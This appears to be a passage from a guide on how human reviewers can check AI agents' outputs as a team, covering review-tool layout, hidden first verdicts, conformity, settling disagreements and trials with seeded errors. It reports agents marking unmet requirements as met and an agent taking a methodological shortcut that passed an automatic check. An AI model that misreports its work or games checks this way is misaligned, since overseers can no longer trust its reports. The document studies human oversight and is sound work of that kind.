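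A reasonable-looking plan is weak evidence that an output is sound if most faulty outputs have one too. Suppose that 171 of the 180 sound outputs on the Monday list have a reasonable-looking plan, and so do 17 of the 20 faulty ones. Seeing such a plan should lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9%. A reviewer who rejected only the outputs without one would catch three of the 20 faulty outputs.

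For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

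| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Seconds per answer when catching an error | 271 | 230 |
| Seconds per answer overall | 233 | 221 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages and averages. The detection rate was 54% with both displays, so the small gain in accuracy (g = 0.18, where g is a difference measured in standard deviations) came entirely from fewer false alarms.

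The faster error-finding mentioned earlier (g = −0.65) could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The rise in confidence after a missed error was larger (g = 0.85), though the lower end of its interval is close to zero. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

The green ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. A safer checklist might leave the requirements unticked for the reviewer to check, though the study did not test this.

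A checklist that covers only the result can also miss a bad method. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Such a shortcut might not matter for a figure that a firm needs once, but it matters a lot in a script that will run every month on new data, so the checklist for that script should include the method.

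The lead researcher there also used a quick visual check. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a plot should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can still look right when every label is off by one video frame. A chart like this is worth putting at the top of the screen, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

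All three interface studies tested people working alone, so they don't show whether a shared checklist would lead colleagues to miss the same faults. A team could give one reviewer the checklist and the other only the result and its sources. If this lowered the correlation between their misses from 0.5 to 0.3, the second reviewer would catch about 3.4 additional faults on the Monday list instead of 2.4. That benefit is speculative, and the reviewer without the trace would be unlikely to spot a bad method.

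### Who sees whose marks, and when

Reviewers should not see a colleague's verdict before recording their own. In the experiments described earlier, this mattered mainly for people with other work to do, but hiding verdicts is easy enough to be a sensible default.

Hiding the tick is not enough, because reviewers can get much the same information from a comment counter, a green row in the list, a note that two colleagues have opened task 41, or a list that leaves out whatever the first reader flagged.

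The tool could reveal verdicts after each output or after the whole batch. Revealing them after each output lets reviewers learn from each other sooner, but a reviewer who sees 30 agreements in a row may start to rely on her colleague. Waiting until the end of the batch avoids this. To avoid delaying urgent corrections, the tool can immediately block the release of any flagged output without showing the flag to the second reviewer.

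Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends much more openness. The article, which promotes one of the company's products, describes teams in which people and agents work in the same threads, so anyone can continue a colleague's work. New channels are public within the company by default. The article gives no data on errors.

A team can share background information from the start, such as what the customer asked for and what the team decided last month. It can share verdicts later, because showing them from the start recreates the problem with task 41. If a reviewer asks the agent to explain a step, the answer should also stay private until the verdicts are shared, because a persuasive reply could sway a colleague who hasn't yet read the output.

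### Who controls the screen

Each person should go through the trace independently on the first reading, because when one member shares a screen, as in the online groups described earlier, everyone follows the same path. Several participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues thought they had checked thoroughly but had missed information, and some had not opened all the screenshots. Colleagues watching such a reviewer's screen would have missed the same information.

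A tool can also let people move freely while showing where a colleague is looking. In *Coordinating cognition* (Brennan, Chen and colleagues, 2008), pairs in separate places wore eye trackers while searching for a letter O among Qs. In some conditions, a marker on the screen showed where the partner was looking. The paper reports that pairs who shared only their gaze found the target faster than pairs who could also talk, because speaking took time to coordinate.

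In *Searching with and against each other*, Niehorster, Cornelissen and colleagues (2017) found that seeing a partner's gaze roughly halved search times compared with searching alone, without increasing errors. Early in each search, partners rarely looked at the same items.

This divides a search efficiently, but it isn't double-checking, because most items get only one reader. Two people who finish in half the time use as many person-minutes as one person. On the Monday list, a pair that split every trace this way would finish in ten hours instead of 20, but would find about 12 of the 20 faults if each part got the same attention as before. Two people who each read every trace independently would find 16.8. Splitting a trace also risks missing faults that depend on steps read by different people, a risk that didn't arise in the experiment because the O was complete in itself.

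Talking can help if it happens before the search begins. *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, a review, describes an experiment by Malcolmson and colleagues in which most pairs who could talk agreed to search separate areas, and this division made them better at detecting targets. Perhaps it helps to agree briefly on who checks what but not to keep up a running commentary, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to settle this.

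Shared gaze is less useful for pointing at something. *Searching with and against each other* describes an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which a novice solved a puzzle with an expert's help. Seeing the expert's gaze helped, but seeing their mouse pointer helped more, probably because people also look at things they don't mean to point out. A gaze display that is too prominent can also get in the way and raise privacy concerns, according to a map-search experiment in *The Impact of Emotion Perception and Gaze Sharing on Collaborative Experience*.

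Few offices have eye trackers, but a review tool can approximate one by highlighting the part of the trace that a colleague has open. The highlight should be off during the first reading, when two reviewers need to read the same steps independently. Once they can see each other's verdicts, a shared pointer can take them both to a particular step without a long explanation. The tool could also mark any parts of the trace that neither reviewer opened.

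### How an output is claimed and closed

People may hesitate to change something they think belongs to a colleague. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) gave 14 teams (30 people in total) a shared document editor for a week. Team members could create AI agents, which replied in the comments with suggested text. Most participants were university students or staff.

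Team members treated the agents' settings as personal. Anyone could edit any agent, but an agent's creator made 10 of the 11 recorded changes. Team members treated the agents' writing as shared, however. They accepted 136 suggestions that one of them had requested, and in 48 cases someone other than the requester accepted. (The logs for one team are missing.) The researchers did not measure errors, so it is unknown whether suggestions were checked better or worse when someone else accepted them.

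People will decide on work they did not request, which is useful for a review team. But one person could close an output for everyone, as happened with a comment when someone pressed "approve" in the editor. A review tool can share each output with the team but let only the reader who recorded a verdict edit it. Colleagues can still disagree with that verdict, and the output closes only when every assigned reader has recorded their own.

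The tool also needs to distinguish between opening an output, claiming it and judging it. If each output has a slot for each named reader that fills only when that reader records a verdict, an opened page won't look like a finished review. Claims should expire after a day or so, so that an output isn't left waiting for someone who has gone on leave.

A team may want to save clicks by recording only flags. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI system's marks on student tests and then design a better interface. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating, and they were unsure what they were responsible for.

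Two of the four groups left accept and reject buttons for individual tests out of their designs. The researchers suggest a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, so that people don't feel they must regrade everything. That suits someone checking only a sample. When a team has promised to read every output, however, a "pass" button is worth the extra click, because without one an unmarked output could be one that somebody passed or one that nobody read.

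The tool can also limit how much work reaches each person. Anthropic describes teams that restrict how much agents do in a day so that people can keep up with review. If three reviewers start on Monday and each have three hours a day, they can read 90 outputs a day once or 45 twice. The weekend's 200 outputs would take them more than two days if one person reads each output and nearly four and a half if two people do.

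### Keeping an objection visible

An objection is easy to lose in an ordinary comment stream. In the editor that Lehmann and colleagues tested, agents added 376 comments while carrying out tasks on whole documents. People accepted only 16 suggestions from comments that agents had started, and ignored some because there were too many. Team members rarely used the comments to talk to each other. They used chat apps and video calls instead, so a reader of the document would not have seen those discussions.

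A review tool should keep objections separate from other comments and show them beside the result. In each objection, the reviewer should name the faulty step and how to check it, such as "Step 3 includes tax, so check the price list." If the discussion moves to a call, someone has to write the outcome under the objection.

An objection also needs to have consequences. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can stop an agent, demand a rerun or contest an output before anyone relies on it. This advice comes from fieldwork and has not been tested as a procedure, but it would mean that someone has to respond when a reviewer spots a fault. On the Monday list, an objection could block release until its author withdraws it or a named person overrules it with a written reason. If the output is released anyway, the objection should stay attached to it for the next user.

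If each written reason takes one minute, a reviewer who explains 21 flags adds 21 minutes to 20 hours of reading. Requiring reasons for all 200 outputs would add more than three hours, so reviewers should be able to pass an output without a comment.

### A layout for the Monday list

This layout is for outputs that need two readers. Experiments with pairs of checkers support only one of its features, the hidden first verdict. The other features are inferences from the interface studies or from how task 41 went wrong.

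| What the tool does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Puts the request, result and requirements first, with links to the trace and no ticks from the agent | Reviewers trust a reasonable-looking process or the agent's own checklist |
| Assigns two named readers and counts only recorded verdicts | Colleagues mistake an opened output for a checked one |
| Hides verdicts, comments and signs of who has opened what until the batch is finished | The second reader relies on the first |
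| Lets each reader move through the trace alone | One person's gaps become everyone's |
| Blocks a flagged output immediately, without showing the flag | Hidden verdicts delay urgent corrections |
| Opens both verdicts together and keeps the originals | People change their first answer to match a colleague's |
| Keeps the output blocked while an objection is open | Someone closes the task before anyone has answered the objection |

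With this layout, the first reviewer still opens task 41, thinks it looks fine and passes it. The second reviewer sees no tick. She reads the request and the result, follows a link to step 12 and finds that the agent has converted prices that already include tax. She flags the output and writes one sentence about the tax. The tool blocks release of the output, but her colleague does not yet see her flag or comment.

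When both reviewers have finished their lists, the shared screen shows their verdicts on task 41 side by side, with one reviewer's objection above them. The other, who passed the task, can open step 12 with one click, and his original pass stays on record even if he changes his verdict.

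## Discussing disagreements and reaching a decision

The two reviewers can settle task 41 in a minute or two by opening step 12 and seeing that the prices already include tax. Many disagreements are harder to settle, such as when one reviewer finds a summary misleading and another finds it fair, or when each knows something the other doesn't. The team then has to talk it over while the AI's answer stays on the screen.

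### What groups did with an AI's predictions

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, ran an experiment close to such a discussion. They asked 326 people, recruited online, to judge whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and earlier crimes, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. Each group talked in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

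| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Confidence after rightly overruling the AI (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

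Groups were about as poor as individuals at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but they were more reluctant to overrule the AI. In signal detection terms, rejecting a wrong prediction counts as a detection and rejecting a right one as a false alarm. Individuals had a detection rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 37%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.26 and a response criterion (c) of about 0.20. Groups had rates of 32% and 24%, which gives a d′ of about 0.24 and a c of about 0.59. A higher c means a greater tendency to accept the AI's prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

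COMPAS was right on only 57% of the defendants in the experiment, so following it more made little difference to accuracy. With a better AI, following it more would raise a team's overall accuracy but also make the team miss more faults. If people rejected outputs on the invented Monday list at these rates, an individual would catch about nine of the 20 faults and a group about six. The group would still judge 72% of the outputs correctly, compared with 61% for the individual, because it would wrongly reject fewer of the 180 sound ones.

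The researchers compared groups with single people, not with nominal groups. If three people with the individuals' rates voted independently, the majority would follow about 55% of the wrong predictions and be right about 59% of the time. If their errors overlapped, the 55% would move back towards the 53% for one person. Either way, a vote without discussion would probably have let through fewer of the AI's mistakes than the groups did, with similar accuracy. (This is a loose comparison, since 43 of the 92 groups had only two members.)

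Discussion did have one clear benefit, a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white defendants, while the gap for groups was under two points.

The experiment differs from a review in important ways. Participants could not check a prediction about the future against evidence, whereas a reviewer can check a price. They were also strangers with no expertise, and people in a pilot study who judged the same defendants without AI were right only 47.5% of the time. The researchers moved 22 people to the individual condition because their groups failed to form. This weakens the random assignment, though the two conditions performed similarly in practice rounds. The researchers did not measure workload.

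### How the AI entered the conversation

A bot posted the AI's prediction as the first message in every chat. Many groups began their discussion with a member writing that they agreed or disagreed with it. Others formed a view from the defendant's record and then cited the prediction as support, and some never mentioned it.

A few groups also used the prediction to break ties, although the rules did not require it. In one chat, a participant thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend but wasn't sure, while another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," and the first gave way, although nobody had offered a new reason.

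Another group overruled the AI. One member said the case could go either way and noted that the AI predicted reoffending. A second disagreed because this was only the defendant's second offence and he had committed the first as a juvenile, and the others accepted this. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups fall back on the AI when all members have weak and conflicting views, and overrule it when one member has a strong view. This is a reasonable guess from the chats, but they did not count how often either happened.

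Groups whose members thought differently also relied less on the AI. The researchers had measured how much race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's unaided judgements. In 13 groups, every pair of members leaned in clearly different directions. These groups agreed with the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79, but they were no more accurate. Choosing reviewers who disagree may make a team defer less to the AI, but the reviewers also need to know something about the task.

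### Facts that only one reviewer knows

Suppose in task 88 the agent recommends moving a customer to a cheaper server plan. All three reviewers can see that the saving is correct and that the last three months' traffic fits within the plan's limit. The reviewer from support also knows that this customer's traffic doubles every December. The reviewer from billing knows that the cheaper plan cuts customers off at the limit instead of charging them extra. Neither fact is alarming on its own, but together they mean the customer's website will go down in December.

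Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts everyone knows point to one answer, while the facts scattered among the members point to another. The idea comes from experiments by Stasser and Titus in the 1980s.

A discussion can bring the scattered facts together, but the odds are against it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all three know will come up 78% of the time, and a fact that only one knows will come up 40% of the time. The two facts that matter for task 88 will both come up only 16% of the time. If asking everyone "what do you know about this that isn't on the screen?" raises each person's chance to 80%, both facts will come up 64% of the time. (These percentages are invented, but facts that more people know will have the advantage whatever the numbers.)

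Reviewers have the same trace in front of them, so differences in what each person knows should be less of a problem for them than for a committee whose members each bring their own papers. Still, few people read every line of a long trace, and two people who have read different parts closely will know different things.

A team that discusses only its disagreements can miss a hidden profile. If the support and billing reviewers each see one fact that looks harmless on its own, both will pass task 88 and the team won't discuss it. For the riskiest outputs, it may be worth asking reviewers to write down one assumption beside each pass, such as "traffic stays about the same".

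### When everyone else agrees

People also change their answers because others agree with each other. They may assume that the others are more likely to be right (informational conformity) or go along to avoid standing out (normative conformity). *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people followed a unanimous group's plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials.

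Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether AI advisers have a similar effect. In their study, 348 people in Japan worked alone on 50 questions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or willingness to go on a second date. They answered each question, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. This table shows how often people with five advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

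| Questions about | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

One dissenting adviser made people significantly less likely to switch on the reoffending and dating questions, but not on the income questions. People could respond this way without feeling social pressure. If the advisers' errors were independent, a unanimous panel would be right about 99% of the time, a four-to-one majority 93% and a three-to-two majority 70%, so a divided panel deserves less weight. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that people were partly counting votes and partly conforming.

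Dissent helped people keep correct answers. Participants who started with the right answer about someone's income kept it 21% of the time when three advisers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and 60% of the time when one of the three dissented. The other two sets of questions showed similar differences. But dissent also made people less likely to accept correct advice. On the income questions, participants who started with a wrong answer switched 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimously right, and 46% of the time when one dissented. Showing dissent therefore suits reviews where missing a fault is much worse than rechecking a sound output.

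People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income and dating questions, but five brought no further gain. When five advisers split three to two, the advice did not make people more accurate, and it made them less confident on the income and reoffending questions. Giving advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how much people relied on them. But these advisers were still software, and people may find it harder to disagree with a manager who is waiting to finish the meeting.

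### Letting the surer person decide

When two reviewers disagree, it seems sensible to go with whoever is more certain. In the right conditions this works better than counting flags. Suppose both reviewers can report exactly how suspicious an output looks to them, in standard deviations, and the team adds the two numbers. If their errors are independent, the pair's sensitivity is

d′ of the pair = (d′ of the first + d′ of the second) / √2

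Two reviewers with a d′ of 1.90 each reach a combined d′ of about 2.69 when they take into account how confident each person is. They reach only 2.29 if they send back any output that either person flags, and 2.45 if both must flag it, because these two rules ignore confidence.

The formula also implies that the pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker one's d′ is more than about 41% of the stronger one's, or above 0.79 in this example. Someone who catches 30% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs has a d′ of about 1.12 and would still help. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.60 would bring the pair down to about 1.77, because the team would give that person's impressions as much weight as the stronger reviewer's. Chiang and colleagues cite research by Bahrami and colleagues (2010) in which the gap in ability between members affects whether a group does better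 than individuals.

The calculation also depends on confidence reflecting accuracy, which is doubtful for this kind of work. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, were usually confident about code in which they had missed a defect. If the more confident person always wins, a reviewer who missed an error can overrule a colleague who correctly flagged it. A team can still use confidence ratings to decide who speaks first and what to check.

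### What talking adds

Software teams have long held inspection meetings, in which programmers go through code together after reading it on their own. In the meeting, they can find a fault that they all missed earlier, but they can also persuade someone to dismiss a real one. The meeting's benefit is therefore its net gain over a nominal group, whose members work separately and have their findings pooled.

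Natali, Marconi and colleagues made such a comparison with logic puzzles in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Master's students in teams of four first answered 19 puzzles individually and rated their confidence. Some teams then had a minute to discuss each puzzle and agree on an answer. After that, they saw the advice of a simulated AI, which was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles, and had another minute to settle on a final answer. Other teams saw the advice straight after answering individually and then had two minutes to talk.

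| | Discussed first | Saw AI advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers combined, weighted by confidence | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| After discussion without AI | 57.9% | not measured |
| Final answer | 75.0% | 78.9% |

In the teams that discussed first, discussion corrected a net six of 38 errors. That is a modest gain for the kind of task on which groups tend to do well, and some of it may come from having another minute to think. The AI's advice, with a further minute, removed 13 more errors. The researchers conclude that discussion with peers improves performance the most, but in these teams the step with AI advice corrected about twice as many errors.

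The final scores don't show which order is better. The text describes six teams, though the statistics imply seven, four of which discussed first. The gap between 75% and 78.9% is about half a standard error even if every puzzle counts as independent, so it could easily be chance. Teams that discussed first also had one minute with the advice, while the others had two.

Teams that discussed first were less likely to abandon a right answer when the advice was bad, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was good. Natali and colleagues suspect groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree stops it from considering other views. The short time they had to consider the advice could also explain this.

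Reviewers need an agent's output before they can discuss it, but they can hold that discussion before asking the agent to defend its work. By analogy with the puzzle teams, this should make them less likely to drop correct flags after a persuasive reply, though they may also keep some mistaken ones.

### A devil's advocate

A devil's advocate is someone who argues against the prevailing view to test it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot in this role, based on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In the experiment, 350 participants in 120 groups again made predictions about reoffending. This time everyone recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and a final majority vote determined the group's prediction.

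Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, which argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority, and either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive versions checked whether each new message contained an argument about the defendant and which side it took, and replied only if the argument supported the view they had to challenge.

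Only the interactive version that argued against the AI significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. This result (p = 0.047) would not be significant after correcting for the four versions tested. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that using a devil's advocate helps catch an AI's mistakes.

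Participants' workload ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups, although those with the interactive devil's advocate that challenged the AI wrote about 198 more words. These groups were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a devil's advocate did (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). A team lead who asks reviewers how the discussion went might therefore drop a procedure that was working.

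The chatbot sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had, and some groups ignored it. A newer model would probably argue better, but it might also persuade people to abandon correct verdicts more often.

Chiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which dissent was more persuasive when the dissenters believed what they were saying. People who only pretend to disagree may also worry about being accepted by the group. A team whose members record their verdicts separately often has a real dissenter already, so it makes sense to hear that person before appointing anyone to disagree. A devil's advocate may be more useful when everyone has approved a high-risk output.

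### Whether a first verdict hardens

Recording a verdict before the discussion protects it from colleagues' influence but might also make people defend it. The evidence is indirect. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, participants recorded an answer before seeing any advice. When a single AI adviser disagreed with them, they still switched to its answer 54% of the time on income questions, 43% on dating and 33% on reoffending. So recording an answer didn't stop many people from changing it. But the experiment didn't compare them with people who hadn't recorded one, and they changed their minds in private, which may be easier than doing so in front of a colleague.

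People may hold to a first answer more firmly when their whole group agrees on it, which would fit the puzzle teams that discussed first and then resisted good advice. That is a reason to record individual verdicts early but to wait until members have looked at the evidence before asking for a team verdict.

People can also become attached to the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who judged a language model's answers, knowing that it was usually, but not always, right. In one of their two studies, participants checked the answers through online research and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Looking something up together may therefore make a team more confident without making it more accurate.

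In the other study, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong, and those are the cases reviewers need to catch. Before a team settles a disagreement, it could ask for the best arguments for passing the output and for sending it back.

### A procedure for settling disagreements

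No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines the most promising features of the separate studies.

1. Each reviewer records a verdict, a confidence rating and the evidence for it, such as a step in the trace, before seeing anyone else's.
2. The reviewer who disagrees with the majority speaks first. If the team is evenly split, the least confident reviewer does.
3. Everyone adds anything relevant that they know from outside the trace.
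4. Someone states the best case for each verdict, and the team opens the evidence that would decide between them. The AI can help to find a document but has no vote.
5. Each reviewer records a final verdict separately. If they still disagree, the output stays blocked and a person named in advance decides by a fixed time.
6. Any remaining dissent stays with the output.

Letting the least confident person speak early is a precaution against conformity, because someone who is unsure can easily drop a useful doubt after hearing two confident colleagues. The studies described here did not test speaking order.

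The rule for breaking a deadlock matters most. The agent produced the output, so letting it break a tie nearly always means passing the output. If a pair settled every disagreement on the Monday list that way, an output would go back only when both reviewers had flagged it, and the pair would find fewer faults than one person working alone. A separate AI checker would be a better tiebreaker than the agent, though not a fully independent one.

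Keeping the output blocked is also reasonable because outputs that reviewers disagree on are more likely to be faulty. About 36% of the Monday outputs on which two independent reviewers disagree would be faulty, compared with 10% of the whole list.

In task 88, the support reviewer flags the cheaper server plan with a confidence of 2 out of 5 and writes, "Is December covered?" The reviewers from billing and engineering both pass it with a confidence of 4. In an ordinary chat, somebody might point out that the agent's sums are correct, and the support reviewer would probably drop the question.

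Under the procedure, she speaks first. She explains that the customer's traffic doubles in December and that the agent used only the last three months of traffic data. The others then add what they know, and the billing reviewer mentions that the cheaper plan cuts customers off at the limit. The engineer makes the best case for passing the output by arguing that the customer could move back to the old plan before December. The team checks the plan's terms and finds that customers can't change plans for a year. Last December's traffic was 40% above the new limit. All three now flag the output.

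If last year's traffic figures had been missing, the reviewers might still have disagreed. The team had named the account manager to decide such cases, and the output would have stayed blocked until she did. She would have had until the end of the day, and could have asked the customer what traffic to expect. If she had released the recommendation anyway, the support reviewer's objection would have stayed attached to it, so that whoever changed the plan would know to check the traffic before December.

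## Testing whether the team does better than people working alone

A team cannot judge its detection rate from experience, because it rarely hears about the faults that everyone missed. This is true even of the reviewers of task 88, who would have good reason to think their procedure had worked. To measure the rate, someone has to plant known faults, called seeded errors, among the outputs and count how many the reviewers find.

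### Statistics that mislead

A shared tool can easily report how often reviewers agree, how confident they are, how quickly they close outputs and how few they flag, but all four measures can look good while the team is missing faults.

Reviewers may agree because they are right or because they share a bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51% of those cells on average, and majority votes of seven people missed more.

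AI help can raise agreement too. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief disruptions in sleep recordings, and they differed less from each other when an AI system helped them. They also became more accurate, but only as measured against the clinical standard that the AI had learned from. When the AI is wrong, its help could make people agree on a wrong answer.

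High confidence is no better as a sign, because people can become more confident without becoming more accurate, as they did with the new trace display described earlier.

Reviewers who close an item quickly may have stopped looking too soon. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added extra displays with known targets, students took longer to decide that an ordinary display had no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8) and found more of the Ts in ordinary displays. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the extra displays again raised detection but did not slow people down, so neither fast nor slow decisions reliably indicate how well people detect targets.

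A low flag count is just as ambiguous. On the invented Monday list, a lone reviewer flags 21 of the 200 outputs. Suppose she flags only 12 the following week. The agent may have improved, with 2% of its outputs faulty instead of 10%. Or she may have become more reluctant to flag, and now catches about 43% of the faults instead of 60%. Either change would produce about 12 flags, but measuring how many seeded errors she catches can help distinguish them.

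### Setting up three conditions

A firm can recruit reviewers in pairs and give each pair three batches of 200 outputs, with 20 seeded errors in each batch. One member of the pair reviews one batch alone. Both members review another batch separately, and an output is sent back if either flags it. They review the remaining batch together in the shared interface, using the procedure the firm wants to test.

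Each pair should work in all three conditions, so that differences in skill between pairs are not mistaken for effects of teamwork. The firm should also vary the order of the conditions, because people get faster with practice. It has to fix the rule for combining separate verdicts before the trial starts, or it could pick whichever rule makes its preferred arrangement look best.

Both two-person conditions get 40 person-hours per batch, including discussion. If two people in the shared interface talk for two hours, they use four person-hours and have 36 left for reading. The separate reviewers can spend those four person-hours rechecking outputs they were unsure about.

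People may read less carefully when they know that a colleague will read the same outputs, so one member's verdicts from the separate condition may not be a good substitute for the lone condition. Comparing the lone reviewers with the individual members of separate pairs shows whether that happened.

The person who writes the seeded errors should sort them by type and severity and divide them evenly among the batches. Each error can appear once in every condition, as long as different people see it each time. If that person alters a result, the trace has to match it, or reviewers will catch the inconsistency instead of the seeded error. The tool must block every seeded output from release, whatever the reviewers decide.

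Planting one fault in each output keeps the scoring simple. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted four errors in each copy of a scientific paper and varied their severity at random. The AI reviewers it tested were no less likely to find an error when the others in the same copy were more blatant. But every copy had four errors, so the test could not show whether the presence of other errors affects detection.

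### What to record

For each condition, the firm needs six things:

- the detection rate, counting a flag only if the reviewer names the actual fault
- the false alarm rate
- the severity of each missed fault, for example in hours of work lost
- person-hours, including discussion
- the effort that each member reports, kept separate instead of averaged
- faults found only through discussion, and correct flags dropped because of it

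Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Accuracy* that a trial counting only the errors caught can miss a large rise in false alarms. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, and varied how much detail the accompanying trace gave. The models caught 99% to 100% of the errors at every level of detail, but as the traces became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The checkers were all AI systems, so the result doesn't show how people respond to more detailed traces.

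Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two separate rates. In Berger and colleagues' signal detection model of advice-taking, a person who is less accurate than the AI does better by accepting more of its advice. Reviewers who let more of the agent's mistakes through could therefore score higher in a trial that measures overall accuracy.

A flag on an output with no planted error may still identify a real fault. Someone who does not know which condition the flags came from should check each such flag before it counts as a false alarm.

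The severity of missed errors matters because oversight is meant to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so ten missed typos should not count for more than one missed error that deletes a customer database.

The firm should also track each output to its final status, because reviewers may spot a problem without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of these cases, hardly more than the 17% for ratings the AI had got right.

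Studies of software inspection have measured how much meetings add to individual review. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the faults that members of 31 teams listed before their meetings with the faults the teams reported afterwards. The pooled individual lists were significantly better for every class of fault. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a study by Votta in which meetings increased the number of errors found by only 8%, and another by Porter and Johnson in which meetings were neither more nor less effective than individual inspection. A team reviewing AI outputs can compare its individual and team results in the same way if its tool saves each reviewer's first verdict.

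### How many faulty outputs the trial needs

Suppose the firm wants to be able to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power) and a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level). The number of faulty outputs needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

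where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for that level and power. With 0.60 and 0.75, n is about 150.

This assumes that every verdict is independent of the others, which is not true when the same pair judges 20 faulty outputs. A skilled pair will catch most of them and a weak pair will miss many, so 20 verdicts from one pair give less information than one verdict from each of 20 pairs. If m is the number of faulty outputs per pair and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same pair, the required number grows by a factor of

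1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the pairs' true detection rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, ρ is about 0.05. With 20 faulty outputs per pair, the factor is 1.95, and the trial needs about 290 faulty outputs per condition, or 15 pairs. It needs more if the pairs vary more in skill. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%. If half the pairs had the beginners' detection rate and half had the advanced programmers' rate, the trial would need about 640 faulty outputs per condition.

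Having each pair work in all three conditions recovers some of this loss, because a strong pair raises all three results. Using many different faults matters too. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 verdicts but only 19 tasks, so they used the task rather than the verdict as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

At six minutes per output, each pair would spend 100 person-hours on its three batches, and 15 pairs would spend 1,500. Each of the 30 people would spend 50 hours, mostly on ordinary outputs that the firm has to review anyway. A team of three cannot run this trial alone in a reasonable time, but several teams could share it.

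### Reading an invented result

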